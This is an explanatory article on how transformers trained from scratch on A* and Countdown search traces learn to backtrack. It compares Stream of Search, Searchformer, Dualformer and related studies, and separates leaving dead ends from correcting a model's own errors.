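# Backtracking learned by transformers trained from scratch on synthetic search traces

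## Search, search traces and training from scratch

A backtracking program builds a solution one step at a time. When a partial solution cannot be completed, the program drops the latest steps and resumes from an earlier point. Programmers use backtracking for Sudoku, route-finding, scheduling and many other problems with too many combinations to try every one.

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It produces text one token at a time (a token is a word, a number or a fragment of either), choosing each based on all the tokens before it. Two groups trained transformers to write out whole searches, including failed attempts. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the number game Countdown, and *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) used mazes and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Both groups trained from scratch,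 meaning they started from random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), so their models had no earlier training on human writing. Any backtracking by such a model comes from program-generated search records or from later training on its own attempts.

### One small tree, searched three ways

A search problem has a start, a goal and a set of allowed moves. A state is everything about the current position that affects what can follow. In a maze, the state is the current cell; in Sokoban, it is the positions of the worker and every box. A search tree has the start state at the top and, below each state, the states one move away.

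The worked example in artint.info's *3.5 Uninformed Search Strategies*, a chapter of an online AI textbook, is small enough to follow by hand. A delivery robot stands at A and must reach G:

```
A
├── B
│   ├── E
│   └── F ── D ── H ── G
├── C ── J ── G
└── D ── H ── G
```

D appears twice because two routes lead to it. E has no onward moves, so it is a dead end, meaning a state from which no solution can be reached. Some dead ends are harder to spot. In Sokoban, one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable even though many legal moves remain.

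All three algorithms below keep a frontier, the collection of routes found but not yet explored. They differ in which route they take from it next.

Depth-first search continues from the most recently discovered state. Trying neighbours in alphabetical order, it goes from A to B to E, finds nothing there, and returns to B to try F. This is backtracking, which means leaving a branch of the search and resuming from an earlier state. The search then goes from F through D and H to G, where it stops with the route A–B–F–D–H–G. Depth-first search needs little memory because it stores only the current route and the untried options along it, but it accepts the first route it finds, even if a shorter one exists.

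Breadth-first search takes the oldest node on the frontier. It looks at B, C and D before anything deeper, then at E, F, J and H, and returns A–C–J–G, which has three steps, the fewest possible. Its drawback is that the frontier grows exponentially with depth. It also switches constantly between branches, whether or not the branch it leaves has failed, so "turning back" is not a distinct event in this kind of search.

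A* (pronounced "A star") also uses costs. It scores each route by adding the cost so far to a heuristic estimate of the cost still to come, and it follows the route with the lowest score. artint.info's *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search* supplies numbers for the same map. Reaching B costs 2 and the estimate from B is 5, so B scores 7; D scores 4 + 6 = 10 and C scores 3 + 9 = 12. A* follows B and finds E (4 + 3 = 7) and F (5 + 5 = 10). E has the lowest score on the frontier because it lies close to the goal, but no road leads from E to the goal. A* moves E to the closed set, the states it has already dealt with. F and D tie at 10. If it takes F first, the only way on is to D, at a higher cost than the direct route to D already on the frontier, and the version of A* that Lehnert and colleagues use discards such duplicates. It then takes D, H and finally G, at a total cost of 11, compared with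 14 for the depth-first route. A* never follows C, because C's score of 12 exceeds the cost of the solution, and an estimate that never overshoots the true cost guarantees that no route through C is cheaper.

### From a run to a sequence of tokens

A transformer needs this run as a string. Lehnert and colleagues log one line each time A* adds a state to the frontier ("create") or moves it to the closed set ("close"), followed by the cost so far and the estimate. The finished plan comes last. With letters in place of maze coordinates, the run above becomes:

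```
create A c0 c7
close  A c0 c7
create B c2 c5
create C c3 c9
create D c4 c6
close  B c2 c5
create E c4 c3
create F c5 c5
close  E c4 c3
close  F c5 c5
close  D c4 c6
create H c8 c3
close  H c8 c3
create G c11 c0
close  G c11 c0
plan A
plan D
plan H
plan G
```

This is a search trace, which records the steps of a search algorithm as tokens, including failed branches. No "create" line follows "close E", and the next line concerns a state elsewhere in the tree. These are the only signs of the dead end, as the trace contains no "go back" line.

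Gandhi, Lee and colleagues write the current state, the goal, the goal checks and the moves between branches into the text, but leave out the heuristic values. They reason that a model may form its own version of an unwritten operation and improve on it. In their traces, a line such as "Moving to Node #0,4" can mark either a jump or an ordinary step down to a child, so a count of these lines is not a count of backtracks.

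Training on such strings is supervised training, which means learning from examples that come with the right answer. Here the right answer at every position is simply the next token of the log. Write *p* for the problem and *r*₁, *r*₂, … for the tokens of the trace. Training adjusts the weights to maximise

log P(*r*₁ | *p*) + log P(*r*₂ | *p*, *r*₁) + log P(*r*₃ | *p*, *r*₁, *r*₂) + …

averaged over the dataset. The formula has no term for whether a step was useful. "Close E" counts exactly as much as "close D", and a model that fits the data well will walk into E and out again, because A* did.

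In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) give one reason to train a model on search traces instead of training it directly on plans such as A, D, H, G. In training with teacher forcing, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens. Given "A, D", the next token H is easy to read off the map. Choosing D rather than B or C is hard because it requires looking ahead to the goal, and the easy tokens teach the model nothing about how to do that. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested transformers on a simple graph with several arms leading out from the start and the goal at the end of one of them. The transformers failed even on new problems of the same kind they had trained on. A search trace breaks the lookahead into small written steps. Lehnert and colleagues built their traces so that the next token can be predicted correctly from any prefix.

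In the mazes of Lehnert and colleagues, solution-only models (trained on problems and correct solutions, without the search that found them) learned to plan when given enough data. Training on traces mainly reduced how much data the models needed and helped on larger mazes.

Many of the experiments then train the model further, using fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, with a reward for success.

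### Why start from random weights

Most language models are first pretrained on trillions of tokens of web text, which includes people correcting themselves in forum answers ("wait, that's wrong") and changing methods in worked solutions ("this approach fails, so let's try another"). A pretrained model may therefore learn to backtrack before any researcher tries to teach it.

There is good evidence that language models can learn to correct errors during pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 snapshots of the open language model OLMo-2 from different points in pretraining. Each snapshot was given problems with a flawed line of reasoning attached, followed by the word "Wait,". In 231 of the 240 combinations of snapshot and dataset, the model recovered from at least one planted error. One small snapshot, about a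 twentieth of the way through its training, continued with "we forgot the cow!" and a new answer. When the flawed reasoning came from the model's own earlier failures, the count fell to 154 of 240. "At least one" is a low bar, and every snapshot of the same size had already got the own-error problems wrong, so the gap between the two counts partly reflects harder questions. Still, training on web text alone had produced some recovery from both kinds of error. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) similarly found that the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B produces written self-reflection, but far less often than a version fine-tuned for reasoning.

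The behaviours a model learns in pretraining also affect how much it gains from later training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two pretrained models of similar size on Countdown with identical reinforcement learning. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked, while Llama rarely did. Fine-tuning Llama on examples of these behaviours before reinforcement learning allowed it to catch up, even when every example ended in a wrong answer. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful attempts.

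If a pretrained model backtracks after being fine-tuned on search traces, the traces may have taught it to, or they may have drawn out something it learned from human prose. Training from scratch is a useful experimental control because it removes the second possibility. The drawback is that the model may have a very limited vocabulary. The maze models of Lehnert and colleagues have only coordinates, costs and a handful of commands, so nobody can ask them to check their work. If they never do so unprompted, the lack of any words for doubt may be part of the reason.

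### Three things that go by the name of backtracking

Researchers use "backtracking" loosely, and two papers with the same first author use it for different skills. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues mean a move between nodes of a search tree, while Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues mean explicitly revising an approach after detecting an error.

Every line of the trace is a correct step of A*. The algorithm tries E because E has the lowest score, and leaves it because it is a dead end. Leaving a dead end in this way does not correct a mistake.

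Undoing a planted error is different because, although the mistake and the repair are real, a person or a program chose the mistake and decided where the repair goes. For example, someone might edit the trace to read "create F c6 c5", with the cost wrong by one, and put the correct line straight after it. Several experiments train on such data.

When most people say that a model corrects itself, they mean that it repairs its own error. The model miscalculates while solving a problem, then has to detect the error and correct it without anyone having written the next step for it.

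A model can be good at leaving dead ends but unable to repair its own errors. Suppose that a model copying the trace above writes D's cost as 14 instead of 4. D's score rises to 20, the worst on the frontier. The model still backtracks correctly, trying E and then leaving it, and it applies the rules of A* at every later line. But it ends with a route that costs 14, though one costing 11 exists. The Countdown model of Gandhi, Lee and colleagues made about two arithmetic errors per trace on average, which they counted separately from its dead ends. The solvers that produced its training data do not make arithmetic errors, so the data held no example of fixing one.

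### States that the examples never reach

The general problem is distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those a model encounters in use. It is much older than language models. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies programs that learn by copying an expert, such as one that steers a car in a racing game. If the expert never leaves the road, the data contain no examples of getting back onto it. After one mistake, the learner is in a state the expert never visited, where its training offers little help, and it may keep making mistakes until the end of the run.

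Suppose the learner errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visited, over *T* steps. If mistakes stayed isolated, it would make about *T*ε of them. But each mistake can cause errors in all the steps after it, so the worst case is about *T*²ε. With 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes is about 0.2 if they stay isolated and up to about 40 if each one causes more. Ross and colleagues proposed letting the learner act, asking the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, and retraining on those answers too. The expected number of mistakes then grows roughly linearly with *T*, provided the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes.

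In language models, the same mismatch is called exposure bias (*Looking beyond the next token*, 2025). The model conditions on correct earlier tokens in training but on its own tokens in use. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that an error rate of 1% per token gives an 86% chance of at least one error within 200 tokens. Search traces are much longer than that, but models can often still generate them correctly. On more than 90% of test mazes, the models of Lehnert and colleagues reproduced A* traces thousands of tokens long without one wrong token, which implies an error rate of roughly one in ten thousand or lower. Such a low error rate means the models rarely need to recover from a mistake, but it isn't evidence that they could.

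Search traces give a model practice in backing out of failed branches but not in recovering from miscalculations, because a correct program wrote every line. Planting errors in the training data is an attempt to fill this gap, but whether it works is in doubt. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that fine-tuned language models were significantly worse at correcting their own errors than planted ones.

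One question is whether backtracking learned from synthetic traces transfers to errors and tasks absent from those traces, as reflection learned from human writing seems to. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues left open how well search skills transfer between domains, and between formal and informal problems.

Lehnert and colleagues point out that a trace can grow exponentially with the length of the plan it finds. Long traces take a lot of compute to train on and to generate. The obvious remedy is trace shortening, which is any change to training that makes the written search shorter while keeping the task the same. In the small tree, deleting the two lines about E would leave the plan intact, but those are the only lines from which the model could have learned to leave a dead end.

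## Stream of Search and the number game Countdown

Gandhi and colleagues trained one model on complete searches, including dead ends, for half a million Countdown problems, and another on only the solutions to those problems. They then compared the two models on new problems.

### Countdown and one full trace

In Countdown, named after a television game show, a player must reach a target number by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing a few given numbers, using each exactly once. *Guided Stream of Search* (Moon, Park and Song, 2024) also forbids negative results and division that leaves a remainder.

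Each calculation replaces two numbers with one, so a game with four numbers lasts three calculations. The player chooses from six pairs, then three, then one, with four operations each time, which makes at most 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences. A computer can check them all almost instantly, but the count grows quickly as numbers are added. *ChainSearch* (2026) reports about 31 million ways to order, bracket and combine six numbers, including duplicates. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large instance quickly.

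Gandhi and colleagues used four numbers and targets from 10 to 100. With five numbers, a trace can be 60,000 tokens long, but their model could handle only 4,096 at once.

A three-number game is short enough to show whole. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, work through one in the Stream of Search format, with the target 10 and the numbers 2, 3 and 5. In condensed form it runs:

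```
at #0      [2, 3, 5]                   target 10
           2*5=10    leaves [3, 10]    new node #0,0
to #0,0    3+10=13   13 is not 10      no solution
to #0,0    10-3=7    7 is not 10       no solution
to #0      2*3=6     leaves [5, 6]     new node #0,1
to #0,1    5+6=11    11 is not 10      no solution
to #0,1    6-5=1     1 is not 10       no solution
to #0      2+3=5     leaves [5, 5]     new node #0,2
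to #0,2    5+5=10    10 is 10          goal reached
```

The first calculation gives 10 but leaves the 3 unused, so it doesn't count. No legal calculation turns 3 and 10 into 10, so the state is already a dead end when the solver enters it, but the solver detects this only after trying 13 and 7. It then returns to the start (#0), fails in the same way with 2*3, returns again and succeeds with 2+3.

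The full text also repeats the target and the calculations so far at every state. As in all these traces, the heuristic is not written out, but it explains why the solver tried 2*5 first and why 3*10=30 never appears. Moon and colleagues, who worked from the released code, describe a heuristic that adds up the distances between each remaining number and the target. By that rule, [3, 10] scores 7 + 0 = 7, [5, 6] scores 5 + 4 = 9 and [5, 5] scores 5 + 5 = 10, and the solver tries the lowest score first. It also prunes, or drops without exploring, any branch whose score exceeds the target. The result 30 scores 20, which exceeds the target of 10, so the solver drops it.

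A model that trains on this text sees only the order of the branches and the gaps between them, and has to infer the rule from many examples. The rule isn't even a good one here. The answer is simply 2+3+5, and the solver tries two products before it gets there. (The formula that Gandhi and colleagues print in their appendix compares the target with the sum of the remaining numbers. It would have put 2+3 first.)

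### Half a million searches against half a million solutions

Gandhi and colleagues generated their traces with 12 search strategies. Two are depth-first, and each uses a different heuristic. One heuristic is the distance rule above, and the other measures the distance to the nearest factors of the target, since a player who needs 24 may benefit from making a 4 and a 6. The other ten strategies are breadth-first, and each uses one of these heuristics to keep a fixed number of the best branches at each step, from one to five. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) found that breadth-first searches in Countdown that keep fewer branches give shorter traces but miss the solution more often.

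All 500,000 training problems have solutions, but only 285,501 of the search model's training traces (57.1%) reach one. The rest fail because the solvers prune and because the researchers limited the amount of search. Goodman (2024), a co-author of the Stream of Search paper, gave the second reason in *Learning to Reason, Insights from Language Modeling*. The solution-only model, by contrast, was trained on 500,000 solutions.

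Both models were GPT-Neo transformers with 250 million parameters, trained from random weights for the same number of steps. A problem counted as solved if a correct path appeared anywhere in the output. On 10,000 problems with targets seen in training but new input numbers, the search model solved 51.27% and the solution-only model 25.73%. Gandhi and colleagues also held out a tenth of the targets from training. On problems with those targets, the search model solved 49.00%, and the solution-only model again solved far fewer.

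The search model did slightly worse than the average of the solvers it had learned from. Its task was also harder, because the computer does a solver's arithmetic, while the model has to generate the result of every calculation itself.

The twofold gap between the models probably overstates the value of training on dead ends. A successful trace visits 75 states on average, so the search model gets many attempts at a problem where the solution-only model gets one. The solution-only model may also have been weaker than such models can be. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 500,000 Countdown solutions until it stopped improving, and it solved 45.8% of four-number problems. Their solutions took about 25 tokens each, and they went through the data 40 times. According to the published settings, Gandhi and colleagues went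 through theirs about ten times, at a thirtieth of the learning rate. Ye and colleagues list Stream of Search at 54.2%, which matches its best result on held-out targets after further training. A solution-only model with 303 million parameters and a million examples reached 53.3%.

Moon and colleagues also found a bug in the original code. When a problem contained the same number twice, the program that wrote out the solutions could delete both copies after using one. In their example, with the numbers 28, 23, 28 and 14, the second 28 disappears after the first calculation, which makes the written solution invalid. The bug harmed only the solution-only model, but it is unlikely to explain much of the gap because it affects only problems with repeated numbers. The model trained on search traces still does better when both models learn from 500,000 problems, but its lead looks closer to eight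 points than twenty-five, and some of that lead comes from the extra attempts.

### Leaving a branch without fixing the sum

Ye and colleagues also looked at how solution-only models fail. Given 16, 4, 40 and 51 and the target 87, their model wrote 51−40=11, then 16×4=64, then 11+64=87. The last equation is false, since 11+64 is 75. False equations made up 0.2% of first steps, 7.2% of second steps and 48.9% of third steps. The model usually chooses badly at the start, reaches a last step where no correct equation gives the target, and writes the target anyway. Its training data contains no examples of abandoning an attempt and starting again.

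A model trained on search traces can write that a result misses the target and then backtrack. The model of Gandhi and colleagues does this very reliably. They report a 0.8% rate of state exploration errors, which are jumps to a node with no parent in the tree, and their table gives this as 0.008 per trace. Arithmetic errors are far more common, at 2.2 per trace on familiar targets and 2.5 on held-out ones.

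Suppose the model makes such an error in the small trace above and writes 2+3=6, leaving [5, 6]. It tries 11 and 1, which both miss the target, so it returns to the start and picks another branch, such as 2+5=7 and then 3+7=10. The answer is right and the trace looks like a recovery, but the model left the first branch because its results missed the target. It would have done the same if the sum had been correct and the branch could not reach 10. It never goes back to 2+3, so if that had been the only way to reach 10, the miscalculation would have made it fail. An error that wrongly produces the target, such as 10−3=10, is worse because the model then reports success and stops.

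Gandhi and colleagues argue that teaching a model to backtrack addresses the snowballing of errors. It does in one sense, because a wrong sum spoils only one branch of the search. This makes the search more tolerant of errors, which is different from the model correcting them.

The paper doesn't directly measure whether the model ever corrects an arithmetic error, because it counts the errors without tracking what happens to them afterward. Correction seems unlikely, since the solvers' traces contain no examples of it and the format has no line for redoing a calculation. The model could in principle correct an error without marking the correction, by returning to a node and listing the numbers that should have been there. Gandhi and colleagues would probably have counted that as a node with the wrong set of numbers, and they found only 0.018 of those per trace, less than one for every hundred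 arithmetic errors.

### Training on its own searches

Up to this point the model had only copied solvers. Gandhi and colleagues then let it learn from its own attempts, in two ways.

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is the simpler of the two. The model attempts training problems, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the attempts vary. A program discards the traces that fail to reach the target and keeps 100,000 that succeed. The researchers fine-tune the original model on these traces, use the fine-tuned model to generate a new batch, and repeat, starting each round of fine-tuning from the original weights. Accuracy levelled off after three rounds.

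APA (Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment) is a form of reinforcement learning that also uses the failures. It needs two extra copies of the model. One learns to predict, from a partly written trace, how much reward the finished trace will earn. The difference between what a token leads to and what this copy predicted is the token's advantage, *A*. The other copy, the reference, keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. For text so far *s* and next token *a*, training minimises

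( log π(*a* | *s*) − *A*/λ − log π_ref(*a* | *s*) )²

where π is the model's probability for the token, π_ref is the reference copy's, and λ sets how strongly the reference holds the model back. The expression is zero when π equals π_ref multiplied by e^(*A*/λ). Gandhi and colleagues set λ to 2, so the training pulls a token with an advantage of 1 towards about 1.65 times its reference probability. Whenever progress stalled they replaced the reference with the current model, three times in all.

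The reward in APA depends on both success and trace length, so it favours short searches. This is an early case of trace shortening.

| Model | New inputs | Held-out targets | States per correct trace | Arithmetic errors per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search traces only | 51.27% | 49.00% | 75.0 | 2.2 |
| After STaR | 55.59% | 53.34% | 66.2 | 1.9 |
| After APA | 56.52% | 54.23% | 64.7 | 0.7 |

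The last two columns are for familiar targets. Gandhi and colleagues describe the accuracy gains as about 5 and 6 points, but their tables give 4.3 and 5.3. Correct traces became shorter under both methods, although STaR doesn't explicitly reward brevity. This is probably because long searches often reach the length limit before they succeed, so a filter that keeps only successes keeps mostly short traces. APA also cut arithmetic errors by more than two thirds, but this doesn't show whether the model had begun to correct the errors it made.

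The number of tokens a model can write greatly affects its performance in Countdown. Zhang and colleagues limited the models they trained from scratch to 512 new tokens, and the two they examined most closely solved about 80% of three-number problems but only 10 to 20% of four-number ones.

Reinforcement learning doesn't shorten traces by itself. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a similar from-scratch model on traces that mix depth-first and breadth-first search, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The model's accuracy rose by 2.7 points to 60.0%, but it generated 20.9% more tokens.

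### Did the models find new strategies?

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that their improved models may have discovered new ways to search. To measure how similar the model's search was to each solver's, they divided the number of states both visited on a problem by the number of states in the longer search, so a score of 1 would mean identical searches. Before any self-improvement, the model was most similar to depth-first search with the distance heuristic (0.57) and least similar to breadth-first search with five branches (0.27).

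A model that copies one solver on one problem and another on the next would be expected to overlap moderately with every solver, so these figures aren't evidence of anything new. Speaking six months after the paper, Goodman called what the model had learned a "sort of bad mixture of heuristics".

After training with STaR or APA, both models visited more of the states that the factor heuristic favours. The APA model's searches also became less like the solvers' overall. The first change looks like a change in how often the models used strategies they already had. The second could reflect a new strategy or just less accurate imitation of the old ones.

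More strikingly, the improved models solved about 36% of 10,000 training problems on which the solver's original trace had failed. But each trace used only one of the 12 strategies, and another would often have solved the same problem, so the models could have achieved this result by switching between known strategies.

The result of the second test is harder to dismiss. The researchers collected 10,000 problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve, and the improved models solved about 4% of them, which they could not have done by faithfully copying any one solver. But these problems are hard only for solvers with strict pruning rules. A program without such rules would solve them all, since none has more than 1,152 sequences to check. Any search that departs from the rules, even by accident, will find some of the solutions they exclude. The paper does not compare the models with the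 natural control, a solver that picks branches at random and visits as many states as they do. The 4% is therefore good evidence that the models depart from the strategies they were trained on, but weak evidence that they learned better ones.

Later results also suggest that reinforcement learning has done little to improve the choice of branches. Pan and colleagues built a version of their model that hands parts of the search to parallel copies of itself, each with its own limited context window. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%. But when they made the model use the maximum of ten copies, accuracy was 83.2% before this training and 83.3% after it, so nearly all of the gain had come from searching more. Goodman said that the gains from STaR and APA were also small and reached a ceiling, and speculated that further gains would require more aggressive exploration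 during training.

Changes made without self-improvement had equally large effects. When Moon and colleagues retrained the original model on the original data, it solved 50.4% of problems with familiar targets. With their repaired data it solved 53.5%, and a GPT-2 model of the same size as the original GPT-Neo solved 57.5%. The seven-point rise from 50.4% to 57.5% is larger than the gain from either STaR or APA.

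### Feeding in steps of known solutions

STaR can only learn from problems that the model already solves, even though the researchers know a solution to every training problem. To test whether those solutions could help, Moon and colleagues first gave the search model the opening steps as a hint and let it continue. It solved 73% of training problems when given one correct step and 92% when given two. After two correct steps, only two numbers remain and there are at most four ways to combine them, so a lack of room to search is very unlikely to explain the 8% it still failed. Likely causes include arithmetic errors and abandoning a good branch.

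These hinted traces would make poor training data. A search that goes straight to the right branch is unlike anything the model would write, and the model assigned lower probability to traces whose hints contained more steps. Fine-tuning on such traces could damage the search skills the model already had, so Moon and colleagues inserted the hints into failed searches.

In one example, the target is 26 and the numbers are 84, 2, 14 and 15. The model's search fails. Its second branch from the start was 84/2=42, but the known solution begins with 14+15=29. A program replaces 84/2=42 with 14+15=29, both where the branch first appears and where the search enters it, and deletes everything after that point. The failed exploration of the first branch stays in the trace. The model then continues from 84, 2 and 29, and may find 2×29=58 and 84−58=26. If it fails again, the program inserts the next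 step of the solution in the same way. The researchers fine-tune the model on the traces that succeed, and run the whole procedure three times.

This method, called Guided Stream of Search, raised accuracy by 13 points over the starting model and beat STaR by 7. Reinforcement learning with PPO then raised accuracy to 75% on familiar targets and 73% on held-out ones. PPO without the guided stage reached 65% and 66%. Running STaR before PPO did not improve on those results, and a bonus reward for visiting states on the known solution added less than a point.

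The guided model and the STaR model start with the same ability to leave a dead end, so they differ in which branches they try. The guided traces add a good choice after a failure, one the model often would not have made itself. They don't add practice in self-correction, because the program overwrites the bad step before the model trains on the trace. The finished text therefore contains failed branches followed by better ones, but no false calculations followed by corrections.

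## Searchformer and Dualformer on shortened A* traces

Unlike the Countdown traces, the A* traces of Lehnert and colleagues include the scores that guided the search, so a reader can check them line by line. To build Searchformer, Lehnert and colleagues trained a model on these traces, then fine-tuned it on the shortest successful traces it generated. In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) instead shortened the traces by deleting parts of them at random during training.

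### An A* trace with a dead end in it

Lehnert and colleagues explain their format with a 3-by-3 maze. The version below changes the goal and walls to create a dead end. S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall.

```
y=2    S  #  .
y=1    .  .  .
y=0    .  #  G
     x=0  1  2
```

One A* run on this maze gives the following trace. The comments on the right are not part of it.

```
create 0 2 c0 c4    the start
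close  0 2 c0 c4
create 0 1 c1 c3
close  0 1 c1 c3
create 0 0 c2 c2    two options with
create 1 1 c2 c2    the same score, 4
close  0 0 c2 c2    a dead end
close  1 1 c2 c2    the search resumes here
create 2 1 c3 c1
close  2 1 c3 c1
create 2 0 c4 c0    the goal
create 2 2 c4 c2
close  2 0 c4 c0
plan   0 2
plan   0 1
plan   1 1
plan   2 1
plan   2 0
```

Each search record has five tokens because two coordinates replace the single letter in the earlier example. The estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls.

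After visiting the corner (0, 0), A* jumps to the centre cell (1, 1), on another branch, because that cell has the lowest score on the frontier. It doesn't walk back through (0, 1) or erase anything. It would make the same kind of jump if the corner led to further cells with higher scores. So A* backtracks without undoing steps or needing to recognise a failure. In Sokoban, pushing a box into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable, but the estimate still includes that box's distance to a dock. A* therefore keeps trying moves from the lost position until the added steps raise their scores above another branch's.

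A* comes closest to revising an earlier record when it finds a lower-cost path to a cell already on the frontier. It then writes a second "create" record for the cell, with the lower cost. The first record gave the lowest cost known at that point, so it wasn't a mistake.

### Complete traces against bare solutions

Lehnert and colleagues trained maze models with 15, 46 and 175 million parameters. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues, 2024) lists the results for 100,000 training mazes. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the route A* returned.

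| Maze size | Solution-only, 15M | Solution-only, 175M | A* traces, 175M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 93.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |
| 20×20 | 39.0% | 53.5% | 90.4% |
| 30×30 | 13.3% | 19.3% | 70.2% |

Training on traces helps little in small mazes and a great deal in large ones. Making a solution-only model larger does not make up for the lack of traces. Lehnert and colleagues found that even their smallest trace-trained model beat a much larger solution-only one. More training data helps the solution-only models more, and with enough of it they match the weakest trace-trained ones. Among the trace-trained models, size mattered only when the training set was reduced to 50,000 mazes.

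Lehnert and colleagues attribute the advantage to writing out the search, which lets the model do as much computation as a maze needs, while a model trained only on solutions has to guess the route from correlations. Two later results complicate this explanation.

Nolte and colleagues trained a model of only 8 million parameters without any traces, and it solved 85.5% of the same kind of 30×30 mazes. Their training hides a random share of the tokens and has the model fill them in from the rest, so the model must often predict steps far ahead. They allowed up to 3,000 passes over the training mazes, while the settings of Lehnert and colleagues amount to 64, so the two groups' results are not strictly comparable. But when Nolte and colleagues compared the two training objectives themselves on another type of 30×30 maze, with the same number of parameters and training mazes, changing the objective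 raised accuracy from 18.8% to 93.8%. Written search is therefore not the only remedy for the lookahead problem that Bachmann and Nagarajan described.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, raise a more serious doubt about whether a gain in accuracy by itself shows that a model solves mazes by searching. They trained a model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, pairing each maze with the A* trace of a different maze, followed by the correct plan for the original one. On mazes generated by the method of Lehnert and colleagues, this model solved 89.1%, while a model trained on the right traces solved 56.2%. A trace from a different maze contains no information about the walls of the maze being solved, so the written steps must help in another way, perhaps by giving the network more tokens to compute over before it outputs a plan. Models trained on the right traces may still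 use them. On a second type of maze, 97.7% of such a model's correct plans followed a valid trace.

The traces helped much less in Sokoban. The puzzles had a 7×7 grid with two boxes, two docks and two extra wall cells. Some traces were almost 100,000 tokens long, but Lehnert and colleagues kept only sequences of up to 10,000. They tested on 200 new puzzles and scored by best-of-64, counting a puzzle as solved if any of 64 sampled answers was right. A solution-only model with 45 million parameters found an optimal plan for 86.8% of the puzzles, and a trace-trained model of the same size for 90.8%. A solution-only model with about 750 million parameters reached 92.2%, slightly below the 93.2% of a trace-trained model with 175 million.

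### Training on the shortest traces

Lehnert and colleagues call their shortening method search dynamics bootstrapping. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on A* runs that break ties at random and take neighbouring states in random order. One puzzle then has many valid traces, and the model learns to vary its own.
2. Sample 32 answers from the model for every training puzzle.
3. Discard the answers that do not end in an optimal plan.
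4. Take the shortest answer left, counted in tokens. If it is shorter than the puzzle's original trace, put it in the dataset instead. If not, keep the original.
5. Fine-tune the model on the new dataset for 10,000 steps, and return to step 2 with the fine-tuned model.

Like STaR, the loop keeps only successful attempts, but it also filters them by length. Lehnert and colleagues ran it three times on the smallest Sokoban model.

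| Model (45M parameters) | Solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Solution-only | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| A* traces | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Searchformer, round 1 | 95.5% | 93.5% |
| Searchformer, round 2 | 96.0% | 93.4% |
| Searchformer, round 3 | 95.5% | 93.7% |

Almost all of the gain in accuracy came in the first round, and the later rounds mainly shortened the traces. The full rise from 90.8% to 93.7% is about six puzzles out of 200, and both figures have a standard error of 1.6 points. Su and colleagues provide firmer evidence from 1,000 puzzles. The share of puzzles with at least one optimal answer among 64 rose only from 92.9% to 94.5%, but the share with at least three rose from 84.4% to 91.4%. The loop made the model more reliable but less varied, as the number of distinct correct plans per puzzle fell from 2.9 to 2.5.

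### Is the shorter search a better one?

After the third round, Searchformer's traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that the model discovered a more efficient way to search. The comparison is sound in some respects, since it uses new puzzles and averages A* over as many runs as the model had samples. (They also report that A*'s traces were 34.3% longer than the model's, but that figure uses the shortest of the model's 64 samples.)

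But the 26.8% covers only answers that ended in an optimal plan. When the model found a correct but longer plan, which happened in fewer than 5% of samples, its trace was longer than A*'s. Su and colleagues averaged trace length over all 64 answers to each puzzle, right or wrong. That average rose from 3,600 tokens before the loop to 3,785 after the first round, then fell to 3,507 and 3,283 after the next two, a 9% reduction overall. Their figures don't include A* itself, so they don't contradict the 26.8%, but they suggest that much of the saving disappears when failures are included.

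Selecting the shortest traces also favors runs that break ties luckily. In the small maze above, (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same score, and A* happened to try (0, 0), the dead end, first. A run of the same algorithm that closes (1, 1) first reaches the goal without closing (0, 0), so its trace is one record shorter. In any puzzle, all optimal plans have the same length and every state on the route needs its own records, so whatever the loop removes from a valid trace comes from states off the route.

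Fukunaga (2026), in *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau*, describes how much such luck can change the number of states A* visits. If no move lowers the estimate by more than the move costs, every A* run must visit every reachable state whose score is below the cost of the optimal solution, and ties matter only among states whose score equals that cost. The effect of those ties can be large. In a grid that Fukunaga built to show this, A* visits 10 states on the way to the goal under one standard tie-breaking rule and 27 under another.

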